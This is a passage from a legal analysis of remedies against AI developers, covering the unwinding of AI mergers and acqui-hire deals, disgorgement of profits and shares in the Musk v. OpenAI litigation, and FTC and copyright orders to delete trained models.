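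Chinese authorities began investigating the deal almost immediately, although Meta said it complied with the law. In the spring of 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, ordered Meta to unwind the deal. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) links the order to China's efforts to stop American companies from acquiring Chinese AI talent and technology.

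The companies did carry out the separation. By June Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and told staff to stop using the product, while the founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back, according to Stan's *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (2026). On 11 August Manus announced it was becoming independent again. It told some users that it would delete the data they had generated since Meta's purchase and gave them until 23 August to copy it, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). By early September the founders were back in charge, but China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026) describes the ownership as unresolved and reports that the Chinese technology company Tencent might become the largest shareholder. It is not known how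 much Meta got back.

The episode took about eight months, compared with 12 years for Towanda, partly because Beijing did not have to prove its case at trial or wait for an appeal. Beijing probably also had more leverage than a US plaintiff would, since Meta earns a lot of money from Chinese advertisers.

Manus was also fairly easy to separate. Its agent ran largely on models from other companies, including Anthropic's Claude, so Meta had not acquired a frontier model it could copy. The two businesses had been together for only a few months. However, Meta's engineers may still know what they learned about how Manus works, and deleting user data does not remove that knowledge.

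### Licensing the technology and hiring the staff

In several deals, including Microsoft's with Inflection, a large technology company got most of what an acquisition offers without buying the other company. The other company's investors often receive the licence fee, so they are paid much as they would be in a sale. The amounts below come from press reports.

| Deal | Payment | Who moved | What remained |
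|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection, March 2024 | $650 million | Two co-founders and most of about 70 staff | A company selling AI to businesses |
| Google and Character.AI, August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Both founders and about 30 researchers | The chatbot service and most of the staff |
| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | $2.4 billion | The chief executive, a co-founder and some researchers | The coding product and most of the staff |
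| Nvidia and Groq, December 2025 | $20 billion | The founder, the president and other staff | A cloud computing service |

A court could treat such a deal as a merger. Section 7 covers buying "any part" of a company's assets, and technology is an asset, although a non-exclusive licence is a weaker example than a sale. Britain's competition authority decided in 2024 that Microsoft's arrangement with Inflection counted as a merger, but cleared it because the threat to competition was too small.

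The Saltzer case is a useful American precedent because the court ordered St. Luke's to unwind a deal in which most of what it acquired was people's work. St. Luke's had bought the Saltzer practice's assets and signed a five-year contract for its doctors' services, which the court treated as roughly the same as employing them. But Saltzer's doctors had stayed together as a group and could leave together, whereas most of Inflection's staff joined Microsoft, a much larger organisation.

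A court cannot order the researchers to go back, because American judges do not force people to work for a particular employer. California law also makes most noncompete agreements unenforceable. A judge could release the researchers from any contract terms that discourage them from returning, and forbid the larger company to hire more of the smaller one's staff. Some might return if the smaller company could match their pay, but that is unlikely after a $2 billion deal.

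The licence is easier to unwind, because the judge could cancel it and order the larger company to stop using the technology. That would hurt Nvidia more than Microsoft, because chip designs stay in use for years and Groq still owns its patents, whereas Inflection's 2024 models are long out of date. Cancelling the licence would not give the smaller company anything back, since it never lost the right to use its own technology.

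Windsurf shows how quickly these deals become hard to reverse. Within days of Google's deal, another AI company, Cognition, bought the remaining business. To put Windsurf back together, a court would have to undo both transactions, even though Cognition had done nothing wrong.

A better remedy might be to make the larger company share what it acquired. The judge could order it to license its improvements to competitors, or to supply the remaining business with computing power for a few years. Either order would help competition more than trying to rebuild a company whose founders do not want to return.

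### xAI and SpaceX

In February 2026 SpaceX bought xAI with its own shares in a deal that reportedly valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion. xAI had merged with X, the social network formerly called Twitter, a year earlier, and Musk controlled all three companies.

It is hard to find an antitrust violation in the merger of SpaceX and xAI. SpaceX did not sell AI models and xAI did not launch rockets, so the merger left the number of competitors in each market unchanged. A plaintiff could argue that SpaceX might refuse to launch data centres into orbit for other AI developers, or overcharge them, but this theory is weak because orbital data centres are still mostly a plan.

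A SpaceX shareholder could instead claim that Musk, who was on both sides of the deal, made SpaceX pay too much. Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, lets a listed company set a minimum stake, of up to 3 percent, that shareholders must own before they can sue on its behalf. At the merger's valuation, a 3 percent stake would be worth $37.5 billion. The natural remedy for overpaying is also money, not a separation of the companies.

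If a plaintiff did establish a violation, selling xAI would require a buyer with about $250 billion that was not itself a leading AI developer. A spin-off would be more practical because no one would have to find a buyer or return any money. SpaceX would give its shareholders shares in a separate xAI in proportion to their holdings, so the investors who bought SpaceX shares in June 2026 would keep the same interest in both businesses.

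A separated xAI might not survive, however. xAI was reportedly spending about $1 billion a month in 2025, and a judge would have to ask whether it could raise that much without SpaceX. The judge would also have to decide whether to separate X from SpaceX along with xAI, since xAI trains its models on posts from X and offers its chatbot there.

Even a successful spin-off would leave Musk in control of both companies, because he would receive xAI shares in proportion to his SpaceX shares. The spin-off would therefore not change who decides how xAI develops its models. To change that, the court would have to make Musk sell his xAI shares or transfer their votes to someone else, and it would have to find a violation serious enough to justify doing so.

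### When separation starts to fail

Model weights are the asset that can be lost most quickly, because they are easy to copy. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which can be copied over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in less than half an hour. A monitor who reports every 30 days, as in the St. Luke's case, would learn of the copying much too late. The order would have to control access to the weights from the day the merger closes and require a record of everyone who uses them.

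The buyer may not need to copy the weights, because it can distil the acquired model, which means training its own model on the acquired model's answers. The new model has different weights and may also contain much that came from other sources, so it is hard to say which part a court should take away. If the buyer has already released a distilled model to the public, selling the original business will not bring that capability back under control.

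Staff leave over weeks and months, some to the parent and others to competitors, particularly if their future employer is uncertain. A divested developer could probably replace ordinary engineers, but not always the few dozen people who know why its training runs work. A plaintiff should therefore watch for departures from the research team and for new contracts that tie its members to the parent.

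Shared computing causes problems more slowly, and a judge can do more about them. If the acquired developer has moved its training to the parent's data centres, the order can require the parent to keep supplying computing at a fair price. In JELD-WEN, the court had Towanda's new owner offer doorskins to JELD-WEN for two years, so temporary supply in either direction is familiar. But an AI developer's computing needs may grow several times over in two years, so a contract based on its use at the time of the order could leave it unable to train a competitive model.

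Code and research are the hardest parts of a merged company to divide. Google bought the British AI company DeepMind in 2014 and combined it with its own Google Brain team in 2023. The combined group builds Gemini, Google's main family of models. If a court ordered Google to sell DeepMind now, it would have to decide whether Gemini should go with DeepMind or stay with Google, even though it came from the work of both teams.

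A judge can get around some of this by ordering that assets be copied instead of divided. Unlike the Towanda plant, the code and weights can go to both companies. That may be enough for an antitrust court, whose aim is to have two competitors. It would be a poor result for a plaintiff who objected to the merger because the buyer had weaker safety rules, since the buyer would still have the model.

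## Taking back profits and equity

Disgorgement leaves a merger or restructuring in place and takes only the gains from it, so the judge does not have to divide a company's code or order its investors repaid. The hard part is deciding how much of a gain came from the wrongdoing.

### Measuring the gain

Disgorgement depends on the defendant's gain rather than the plaintiff's loss. The US Supreme Court, in *Sripetch v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026), illustrated this with a 1936 Kentucky case. A man had opened a cave to tourists, and about a third of it lay under his neighbour's land. The neighbour could not reach the cave from his own property and lost nothing from the tours, but the court gave him a third of the profits.

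This helps anyone suing on behalf of OpenAI's nonprofit, which is far richer than it was when Musk funded it. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo told the jury that a bank robber who takes $1 million can't defend himself by saying he left $100 million behind, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026).

The plaintiff can recover only the net profit that the wrong caused, so the amount depends on which decision was unlawful. Microsoft invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI and held a stake worth about $135 billion when the recapitalization closed, a gain of roughly $122 billion. If creating the for-profit in 2019 was a breach of trust, most of that gain might be recoverable. If only the removal of the profit caps in 2025 was unlawful, the court would compare Microsoft's new shares with the capped interest they replaced. If, for example, that interest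 was worth $100 billion, the recoverable gain would be $35 billion.

The defendant can also deduct legitimate expenses. Suppose a developer releases a model in breach of a binding safety commitment, earns $3 billion from it and spends $2.4 billion running it. The court could take the remaining $600 million. If running the model cost more than it earned, there would be no net profit to take, even if the release had added billions to the value of the company's shares. A plaintiff suing over a loss-making developer's conduct should therefore look at what its owners gained.

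Under the *Restatement of Restitution*, the plaintiff needs only a reasonable approximation of the defendant's profits, and any remaining uncertainty counts against the defendant.

### Taking shares instead of cash

A court can order a defendant to hand over shares by imposing a constructive trust, which treats the defendant as holding particular property for someone else, even if nobody set up a trust beforehand. California's Civil Code applies the remedy to anyone who gains something by fraud, the violation of a trust or another wrongful act. The claimant gets any increase in the shares' value and usually has priority over the defendant's ordinary creditors.

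The claimant has to trace the original property to something the defendant still has. If the defendant has sold the shares, the court can follow the money into whatever the defendant bought with it, but an innocent buyer keeps the shares, as with rescission.

An accounting for profits is an alternative that does not require tracing. Justice Clarence Thomas, in a separate opinion in *Sripetch*, wrote that courts traditionally limited this remedy to fiduciaries who misused property and to plaintiffs with a trust-like interest in the money. A charity's directors are fiduciaries, so it would suit a claim that they used the charity's property to enrich themselves.

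Greg Brockman testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). That is about 3.5 percent of the company at its $852 billion valuation. To pay that much in cash, Brockman would have to find buyers for his shares, whereas a court could use a constructive trust to transfer them directly to the OpenAI Foundation. He could argue that he had earned them through years of work, and a judge might let him keep some as fair pay. Sam Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, so a similar order might take much less from him.

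### What federal agencies can recover

The Supreme Court has limited the disgorgement that federal agencies can obtain. In *Liu v. SEC* (2020), a couple had raised nearly $27 million from investors for a cancer clinic that they never built. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the stock market, won an order for almost all of it. The Court held that the SEC could recover only net profits and generally had to return them to the wronged investors. The Court sent the case back because some spending, such as lease payments and medical equipment, might have been legitimate.

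The FTC lost much more in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021). It had won $1.27 billion from the payday lender Scott Tucker and his companies. The Court unanimously threw out the award because the FTC had sued under section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which authorises only injunctions. The FTC can still recover money for consumers under another section, but unless the company broke a formal FTC rule, the agency must first complete its own administrative case and then prove to a court that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. If a developer lied to its customers about safety testing, the FTC could stop the lie quickly but would probably wait years to recover any of the revenue. *AMG* does not limit state attorneys general, who sue under their own laws.

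In *Sripetch*, the SEC sought over $4.1 million from Ongkaruck Sripetch, who had run frauds involving at least 20 penny-stock companies. He argued that the SEC first had to prove investors had lost money. The Court unanimously rejected that argument on 4 June 2026. Investors can be victims if the defendant interfered with their legal rights, even if they lost no money.

The Court did not decide whether a 2021 statute lets the SEC keep the money instead of returning it to victims. Campbell, Nowak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Narrow Supreme Court Ruling Allows SEC to Obtain Disgorgement* that the Court also left open whether disgorgement is available for technical violations that do not invade investors' rights. Justice Thomas argued that SEC defendants should have a jury trial on disgorgement, but no other justice joined his opinion.

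The SEC could seek disgorgement from a listed developer that misled investors about its safety commitments. Under *Liu*, the money would go to the investors, not to the public the commitments were meant to protect.

*Sripetch* interprets securities law and does not bind a court hearing a charity case. But the justices based their rule on general principles of equity, and a donor or charity could rely on the same principles when nobody can show a financial loss.

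### How Musk's expert reached $134 billion

In January 2026 Musk asked for $65.50 billion to $109.43 billion from OpenAI and $13.30 billion to $25.06 billion from Microsoft, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *The Trial of the Century* (2026). The widely reported figure of $134 billion is the sum of the high ends of the two ranges. The low ends total $78.8 billion.

Musk's expert, the economist C. Paul Wazzan, multiplied three numbers to get the OpenAI figure:

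1. The value of the for-profit business. He used $500 billion, OpenAI's valuation in the autumn of 2025, according to Drew, in *What OpenAI Could Owe Elon Musk; An xAI Hiring Spree*.
2. The nonprofit's share of that business, 26.2 percent.
3. The part of the nonprofit's value that came from Musk's contributions, which Wazzan put at 50 to 75 percent.

The nonprofit's stake was worth $131 billion. Half of that is $65.5 billion, which equals the low estimate. Three quarters is $98.25 billion, about $11 billion less than the high estimate, which would require a stake worth about $146 billion. The Foundation's warrant for more shares might explain the difference.

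Wazzan applied the same two percentages to Microsoft's gains from its investments. His results imply that those gains were about $102 billion to $128 billion.

The OpenAI result changes greatly with each input. The rows below start from the low estimate and change one number at a time.

| Change | Value of the business | Nonprofit's share | Musk's part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (low estimate) | $500 billion | 26.2% | 50% | $65.5 billion |
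| Top of Wazzan's range | $500 billion | 26.2% | 75% | $98.3 billion |
| Musk's share of all donations | $500 billion | 26.2% | 29% | $38.0 billion |
| Later valuation | $852 billion | 26.2% | 50% | $111.6 billion |
| Nonprofit left with less | $500 billion | 10% | 50% | $25.0 billion |

At the $500 billion valuation, each percentage point credited to Musk was worth $1.31 billion, or about 34 times everything he gave.

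The last row shows a serious flaw in the formula, which measures what the charity kept. Musk accused insiders of taking a charity's assets, but he would have recovered less if they had taken more and left the nonprofit with only 10 percent of the business.

### The dispute over Musk's percentage

Wazzan based his range of 50 to 75 percent on four factors, which the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026) lists:

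- Musk's share of the money OpenAI received before he left in 2018;
- the stake proposed for him in a 2017 ownership table for a possible for-profit company;
- his stake in xAI;
- his non-monetary contributions.

Musk supplied roughly 60 percent of OpenAI's seed funding, according to *Elon Musk accused of making up math to squeeze $134B from OpenAI*, but his $38 million was 29 percent of the $130.5 million that OpenAI raised from donors in total. Wazzan gave the early money more weight because he thought it mattered more to OpenAI's success. That is plausible, since a new organisation may fail without its first donations, but it doesn't establish how much more weight a court should give them.

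OpenAI's *Defendants' Reply in Support of Motion to Exclude Opinions 3 Through 6* (2026) also challenged the other factors. It argued that the founders never agreed on the 2017 table, which assumed that Musk would invest $100 million in the new company. It also objected that Wazzan used Musk's stake in xAI but ignored smaller stakes in companies such as Tesla. Wazzan credited Musk with recruiting the researcher Durk Kingma but admitted that he did not know who Kingma was.

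Wazzan did not say how much weight each factor had. When asked how much of his range came from Musk's donations, he said all of it. When asked whether that left nothing for the non-monetary contributions, he replied, "All of it is attributed to all of it." He also did not calculate what Altman, Brockman or anyone else had contributed, so nobody could check whether everyone's shares would add up to 100 percent.

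OpenAI's strongest objection was about causation. Wazzan estimated how much Musk helped build the nonprofit, but disgorgement requires estimating how much the defendants gained by breaking their promises. Musk could have contributed half of the nonprofit's value even if nobody had broken a promise to him.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers was also sceptical, and suggested at a hearing on 13 March that Musk's total came from "numbers out of air", according to PYMNTS's *Musk's $134 Billion Claim in OpenAI Case Questioned by Judge*. She still let Wazzan testify, because a damages expert may assume that the defendants broke the law and leave causation to other witnesses, and because she thought the complaint about selective factors concerned how much weight his evidence deserved. She had not accepted his figure, and she never had to choose one because the jury found that the claims were brought too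 late.

Her ruling on Microsoft is more useful to future plaintiffs. Microsoft wanted Wazzan excluded because he had not separated the gains produced by its own misconduct from those produced by OpenAI's. The judge refused, relying on *American Master Lease v. Idanta Partners* (2014), a California case in which investors who had helped a company's founders betray the plaintiff could lose their profit on the company's shares. A plaintiff who proves that an investor knowingly helped a charity's directors break a trust can therefore seek the investor's gains, but must still show which investments caused the harm.

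Gonzalez Rogers also ruled that Musk could not seek punitive damages because his restitution claim was equitable, according to Daily Journal's *Musk can't seek punitive damages in OpenAI fraud case, judge rules*.

### Paying the nonprofit with its own money

Wazzan testified that all the gains he had calculated for OpenAI belonged to the nonprofit, according to OpenAI. In April, Musk decided that the money should go to the nonprofit. On those figures, the nonprofit would have owed up to $109 billion to itself, and only Microsoft's $13 billion to $25 billion would have come from another party. At closing arguments, Musk was still seeking as much as $134 billion for the nonprofit, Bloomberg reported.

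His new request needed a calculation for each person or company that had gained at the nonprofit's expense. At closing, employees and investors other than Microsoft held 47 percent of the business, a stake worth about $235 billion. An expert would have had to take the value of each holder's share, subtract what the holder had paid and the value of any capped interest given up, and then decide how much of the rest came from a breach of trust. This would have been a lot of work, but OpenAI's share register and old contracts would have supplied much of the evidence.

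### What a payment would leave unchanged

A cash payment would not change a developer's directors, models or plans. If the company expected to earn more from another release than a court would take, the threat of a second order might not deter the company.

Transferring shares can do more, because at a company whose ordinary shares elect the board, a large enough transfer to a charity could give the charity control. The OpenAI Foundation already appoints the business's directors, so more ordinary shares would give it money and a larger claim on future growth, but no more control.

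More money also would not necessarily advance the nonprofit's original mission. Molo told the jury that the Foundation had hired its first employees only a month before the trial and that it mainly made grants. A plaintiff who wants the money to pay for independent safety research should ask the court to restrict how the Foundation can use it, or to put the recovered shares in a separate charity with its own board. The Blue Cross settlement in California used new charities this way.

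A very large award could also harm the charity. Musk's January plan would certainly have done so, because Wazzan's formula would have taken half to three quarters of the nonprofit's interest in OpenAI. Sending the money to the Foundation avoids that problem, but if the business has to pay, the award could far exceed its cash and securities. ChatGPT Is Eating the World cites an estimate that OpenAI had $17.5 billion in such assets. Musk sought $109 billion, which was more than six times that amount and about 22 percent of the $500 billion valuation.

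Suppose the court ordered the business to pay the Foundation $100 billion. The Foundation owned about 26 percent of the business, so its shares would lose $26 billion in value, leaving it with a net gain of $74 billion. The Foundation would end up worse off only if the remaining business also lost more than about 70 percent of its value. That would ordinarily be unlikely, but a company that had to find $100 billion at once might be unable to pay for computing, and its investors might refuse to rescue it.

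A transfer of existing shares would avoid this danger. If Microsoft or Brockman gave shares to the Foundation, OpenAI would not have to pay anything. Other employees might leave for a competitor because they worry that a court will take their shares next, so the order should name who must give up shares and protect everyone else's.

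## Ordering a model deleted

A model deletion order requires a developer to destroy a model, whereas a developer that only gives up its profits or shares can keep running the model that earned them. The FTC first used this remedy in 2019, against a company that had trained software on unlawfully obtained personal data. Some FTC officials call it algorithmic disgorgement, although the company destroys the model rather than handing it over.

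In these cases, regulators had usually fined the company and made it delete the training data, which often left the company with most of what it wanted. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) points out that a model can still repeat parts of its training data, or be used to draw conclusions from it, after the data is deleted. The company can also use the old model to help train the next one.

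### The FTC's orders

Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, collected data on tens of millions of Facebook users through an app. The FTC's *Final Order* required the company to destroy the data and "any information or work product, including any algorithms or equations," that came even partly from the data. The order took effect 60 days after the FTC served it, and the company then had ten days to comply. The company was already bankrupt and did not oppose the order. The FTC made similar demands of Aleksandr Kogan, who developed the app, and Alexander Nix, the company's former chief executive.

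Everalbum ran a photo storage app and used customers' pictures to train face recognition software. The FTC alleged that the company misled customers about this and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Under the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, Everalbum had to delete these photos, the face measurements of users who had not consented, and every model it trained on users' biometric data.

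The FTC said that Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children owned by WW (formerly Weight Watchers), collected children's data without proper parental consent. Millar and Marshall report that WW agreed to pay $1.5 million and delete the data within 30 days. WW had 90 days to destroy the models built from it, according to *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022).

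The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for shoplifters and wrongly flagged some customers. The FTC's *Decision* describes the violation as using the technology without taking reasonable steps to address the risks to consumers. The FTC required Rite Aid to delete the images and the models built from them, and to tell outside companies to do the same. HIPAA Journal gives the deadlines. The FTC also required Rite Aid's chief executive to certify compliance every year.

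| Company | What it had to delete | Deadline | Proof of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Facebook users' data and any algorithms derived from it | 10 days after the order took effect | Sworn statement within 30 days after the order took effect |
| Everalbum, 2021 | Photos and videos from closed accounts, face measurements, and models | 30 days for photos and videos, 90 for the rest | Sworn statement for each group |
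| WW and Kurbo, 2022 | Children's data and models trained on it | 30 days for data, 90 for models | Sworn statement about the models |
| Rite Aid, 2024 | Customers' photos and videos, and models derived from them | 45 days for photos and videos, 60 to instruct outside companies | Yearly certification by the chief executive |

The FTC relied heavily on the companies' own statements that they had complied. It could interview Everalbum's staff and demand records, and lying in a sworn statement is a crime. But the order did not require Everalbum to let an outside expert search its servers for leftover copies. A frontier developer would have a much stronger motive to keep a copy, so an order against one should require an independent search.

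Wilf-Townsend traces similar orders up to January 2025, when the FTC imposed them on the data brokers Mobilewalla and Gravy Analytics. The agency has also made exceptions. It let the camera maker Ring keep a model if deletion was technically infeasible. After accusing Amazon of unlawfully keeping children's voice recordings, it barred the company only from using deleted recordings to train models in future.

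No order from 2025 or 2026 is known to have required the deletion of a large general-purpose model. The FTC mostly targeted specialised tools, and the companies either agreed to the orders or, in Cambridge Analytica's case, did not resist. A frontier developer would almost certainly contest such an order. Judges signed some of the agreements, but according to Wilf-Townsend no court had yet ruled on when deletion is appropriate.

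The FTC probably has the power to seek a model's deletion. The Supreme Court's *AMG* ruling limited the FTC's power to collect money, but Wilf-Townsend argues that deletion is still allowed because it involves no payment and prevents future use of the model.

### Destroying a model under copyright law

Section 503(b) of the Copyright Act lets a court order the destruction of unlawful copies when it gives final judgment. It also covers the printing plates, moulds and other "articles by means of which" someone could make more copies.

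A copyright owner could argue that a model is itself an unlawful copy because it has memorised the work, or that it resembles a printing plate because it can reproduce the work. Both arguments have some technical support. Google researchers extracted more than 10,000 passages of training data, word for word, from ChatGPT. But unlike a printing plate, which prints one book, a general-purpose model is mostly used for things unrelated to any particular book.

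The New York Times has asked a court under section 503(b) to order the destruction of every OpenAI GPT model that incorporates its articles. Even if the newspaper proves infringement, the judge can refuse, because the statute provides only that a court "may" order destruction. The newspaper would have to meet the usual test for an injunction.

### What Anthropic had to destroy

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued Anthropic for downloading millions of books from the pirate libraries LibGen and PiLiMi. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated books was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reported. The ruling badly weakened any case for deleting Anthropic's models, because he found the library unlawful rather than the training.

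The parties settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of almost 500,000 books. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín approved the settlement and entered judgment on 20 July 2026, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026).

Anthropic agreed to destroy the original pirated files and any copies made from them. It must do so within 30 days after final judgment and certify the destruction in writing, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports several appeals against the settlement's approval, which may change that deadline. Other court orders may require Anthropic to keep some files as evidence.

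The settlement did not require Anthropic to delete any Claude model. Lieff Cabraser's *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025), an announcement by the authors' lawyers, says Anthropic certified that it had not used the pirated files in any commercial model. The authors kept the right to sue over the models' outputs and over anything Anthropic does after 25 August 2025.

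*Bartz* is therefore a precedent for destroying data. JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026) describes it as the first settlement among dozens of AI copyright suits, so other plaintiffs may still ask for more than that. They would need evidence that the disputed works went into a model the company sells.

### Alternatives to deleting the whole model

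Deleting the weights is technically easy and costs almost nothing, though the developer loses the use of the model. It is also completely reliable if the developer finds every copy.

A developer can replace the model by training a new one without the disputed data. Wilf-Townsend puts the cost of training the largest language models at hundreds of millions of dollars. The developer pays nearly all of this again even to remove one book, because it cannot separate that book's effect from the rest of the finished weights. It also has to find every copy of the book in the training data, including long quotations on other websites, or the new model may learn much of the same text.

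Retraining costs much less if the developer added the disputed data late in training. A developer that used the data only for fine-tuning (extra training that adapts a finished model to a task) can go back to the earlier version and fine-tune it again without that data. Developers can also train parts of a system on separate groups of data and later retrain only the affected part, but they have to plan this from the start, and the system may perform worse.

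The timing of the order can matter more than the cost of training. Suppose the developer with revenue of $3 billion a month could train a replacement in three months for $500 million. Immediate deletion would cost it $9 billion in revenue on top of the training cost if it had no other model to sell. It would pay only the $500 million if the judge let it run the old model until the new one was ready. Such a delay is reasonable in most copyright cases, but not if the model is dangerous.

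Machine unlearning is meant to avoid retraining by adjusting the weights until the model behaves as if it had never seen certain data. It is far cheaper than retraining but has not been very reliable. In MUSE, a 2024 benchmark that Wilf-Townsend cites, Shi and colleagues tested eight methods on models with 7 billion parameters. Most methods reduced the models' ability to repeat news articles and Harry Potter books, but only one avoided serious leaks about which texts had been in the training data. The methods also often made the models worse at other tasks and worked poorly for repeated unlearning requests.

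*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang et al., 2024) found that forgotten material can also come back. After unlearning by methods designed to preserve general usefulness, the models it tested kept about 21 percent of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. Compressing the models by storing each weight less precisely, a common way to save memory, raised the figure to 83 percent. Newer methods may do better, and frontier models are much larger than the ones tested. But a judge who accepts unlearning should require an independent expert to test the model afterwards, including in compressed form.

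Output filters are the cheapest option. They block certain questions or answers without changing the model's weights. Filters work most of the time, but a determined user can often get around them. If users made 10 million requests a day that would produce protected text, and a filter caught 99.9 percent of them, the model would still produce the text 10,000 times a day. That might be acceptable for song lyrics if the developer also paid a fee for each failure, which Wilf-Townsend suggests as a possible remedy, but it would be a poor result for instructions on making a biological weapon.

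A filter also works only while the developer controls access to the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the filter.

### Tracking down the copies

The developer of a frontier model has backups, earlier versions saved during training, compressed versions and copies on servers in several countries. A deletion order should cover all of them and require the developer to list them before deleting anything.

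Some copies belong to other companies. Microsoft, for example, has access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, so an order against OpenAI alone might leave a working copy at Microsoft. Federal injunctions bind the defendant, its employees and agents, and anyone who knows of the order and actively helps to break it. They do not normally bind an independent company that already had its own copy, so a plaintiff who wants every copy deleted has to sue those companies too. The Rite Aid order was a weaker solution because it required Rite Aid to tell outside companies to delete their images and algorithms, but did not require those companies to comply.

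Many customers fine-tune a model through the developer's own service and never receive the weights, so the developer can delete the fine-tuned versions itself. But a customer who did nothing wrong may have spent a year building a product on one of them. The judge could give customers a few months to move to another model, and would have to weigh their losses when deciding whether to order deletion at all.

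Distilled models raise a harder legal question because they are trained on another model's answers and may never have been trained on the disputed data itself. The Cambridge Analytica order covered anything that "originated, in whole or in part," from the data, which could well include distilled models. The Everalbum order covered models "developed in whole or in part using" the data, so a company could argue that a model trained only on another model's answers was exempt. A plaintiff should ask for an order that names distilled models.

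This wording can also reach too far. Developers often use one generation of models to write training examples for the next, so nearly all of a company's later models may descend from a single unlawful one. A judge could limit the order to models that got a large part of their training from the unlawful model, but would need the developer's training records to apply the limit.

Once a developer has released the weights to the public, no court can recall them. Wilf-Townsend gives Meta's Llama as an example. An order against Meta would not reach the millions of copies that other people hold, or the software that tens of thousands of developers have built with them. The court could still stop Meta from using Llama, and might want to, because otherwise a developer could avoid deletion by releasing its model. A plaintiff who fears a release should ask for an order against it at the start of the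 case.

### The dispute over proportionality

Supporters of model deletion see it as a deterrent. Rebecca Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, wrote with two co-authors that companies thinking of training AI on illegally collected data should learn from it that doing so is "Not worth it." Tiffany Li, a law professor, argued in 2022 that a model keeps an "algorithmic shadow" of the data it was trained on, even after the company deletes that data. She proposed making model deletion a right under privacy law but warned that it could harm smaller companies.

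Wilf-Townsend agrees that deletion can be useful but objects to what he calls the "no bad bytes" rule. The FTC's standard wording covers any model that a company trained on any amount of unlawful data. His example is Shakespeare's complete works, which come to about 1.18 million tokens (words or parts of words). OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion. If using Shakespeare had been unlawful, the rule would require OpenAI to destroy the whole model over 0.000009 percent of its data.

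He also worries that, under this rule, a blogger with a claim over a 500-word post could threaten a company's main product and demand a settlement worth far more than the post.

He argues that judges should first estimate roughly how much of the model's value came from the unlawful data. If most of it did, deletion is probably fair. Otherwise, the judge should consider whether the company knew it was breaking the law, how much harm the model still does, and whether a narrower order would work. He compares this to cases about a building that extends onto a neighbour's land. Courts usually let the building stand if the intrusion is small, removing it would be expensive, and the builder did not know about it.

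For frontier models, Wilf-Townsend has the better argument in ordinary copyright disputes. Damages are already a powerful deterrent, because a court can award up to $150,000 for each work a company wilfully infringes. For the roughly 500,000 books in *Bartz*, the maximum would have been about $75 billion. Li's argument is stronger in privacy cases, where each person's loss is hard to measure and the penalties can be small. WW's $1.5 million payment would not deter a company with billions in revenue.

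In *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, Christina Lee describes how regulators and plaintiffs have extended model deletion beyond cases of unlawfully collected data, and asks what makes it suitable for a particular harm. That question is important in governance disputes, which may involve no unlawful data.

### From a broken commitment to deletion

Suppose a developer's charter forbids it to train a model above a certain size without its safety committee's approval, and the chief executive trains one anyway, using only lawful data. No court is known to have ordered a model deleted for a breach like this, and Musk's five requests did not include deletion. A plaintiff would have to adapt one of several existing claims.

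The closest precedent is the FTC's consumer protection case against Rite Aid. The FTC mainly complained that Rite Aid had used face recognition, a risky technology, without reasonable precautions, and the company still had to delete its models. The FTC could make a similar claim against a developer that skipped its promised safety tests and released a model that hurt consumers. But Rite Aid was bankrupt, had agreed to the order and could run its shops without face recognition. A frontier developer would argue that the FTC could solve the problem by requiring the missing tests instead.

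The FTC's claim would be weaker if the developer had kept the model for internal use. The agency would have to identify consumers whom the developer had deceived or harmed, and a broken promise to a safety committee might not meet that requirement.

A charity's director or an attorney general could sue for breach of charitable trust under section 5142 of California's Corporations Code. But the model may be the charity's most valuable asset, and a court would normally rather return misused property to the charity than destroy it. To have the model deleted, the plaintiff would have to show that the model itself threatened the charity's purpose, which would require the kind of safety evidence that was mostly kept out of *Musk v. Altman*.

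Shareholders of a public benefit corporation could ask for an injunction against using the model, but few would want to destroy the company's main product. The rule that some corporate acts are void would not help them much either. A court can use it to declare that shares never validly existed, but the model would still exist even if the decision to train it were declared void.

Deletion fits much better when a company has a model it shouldn't have. If a court unwinds a merger, it can order the buyer to delete its copy of the acquired developer's weights and any model it distilled from them, while the separated business keeps the original. Courts already order companies to return or destroy stolen trade secrets, so this would go only a little beyond existing practice. It would also restore control over the model without destroying anything useful.

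Proportionality also applies differently in governance cases. In a copyright case, the disputed work is usually a tiny part of the training data. But if a developer had no authority to train a model, the whole model came from the breach, and the answer to Wilf-Townsend's first question would favour deletion. The developer could argue that the safety committee would have approved the model if asked. A judge could test this by having the committee review the model now, provided its members were still independent of the chief executive.

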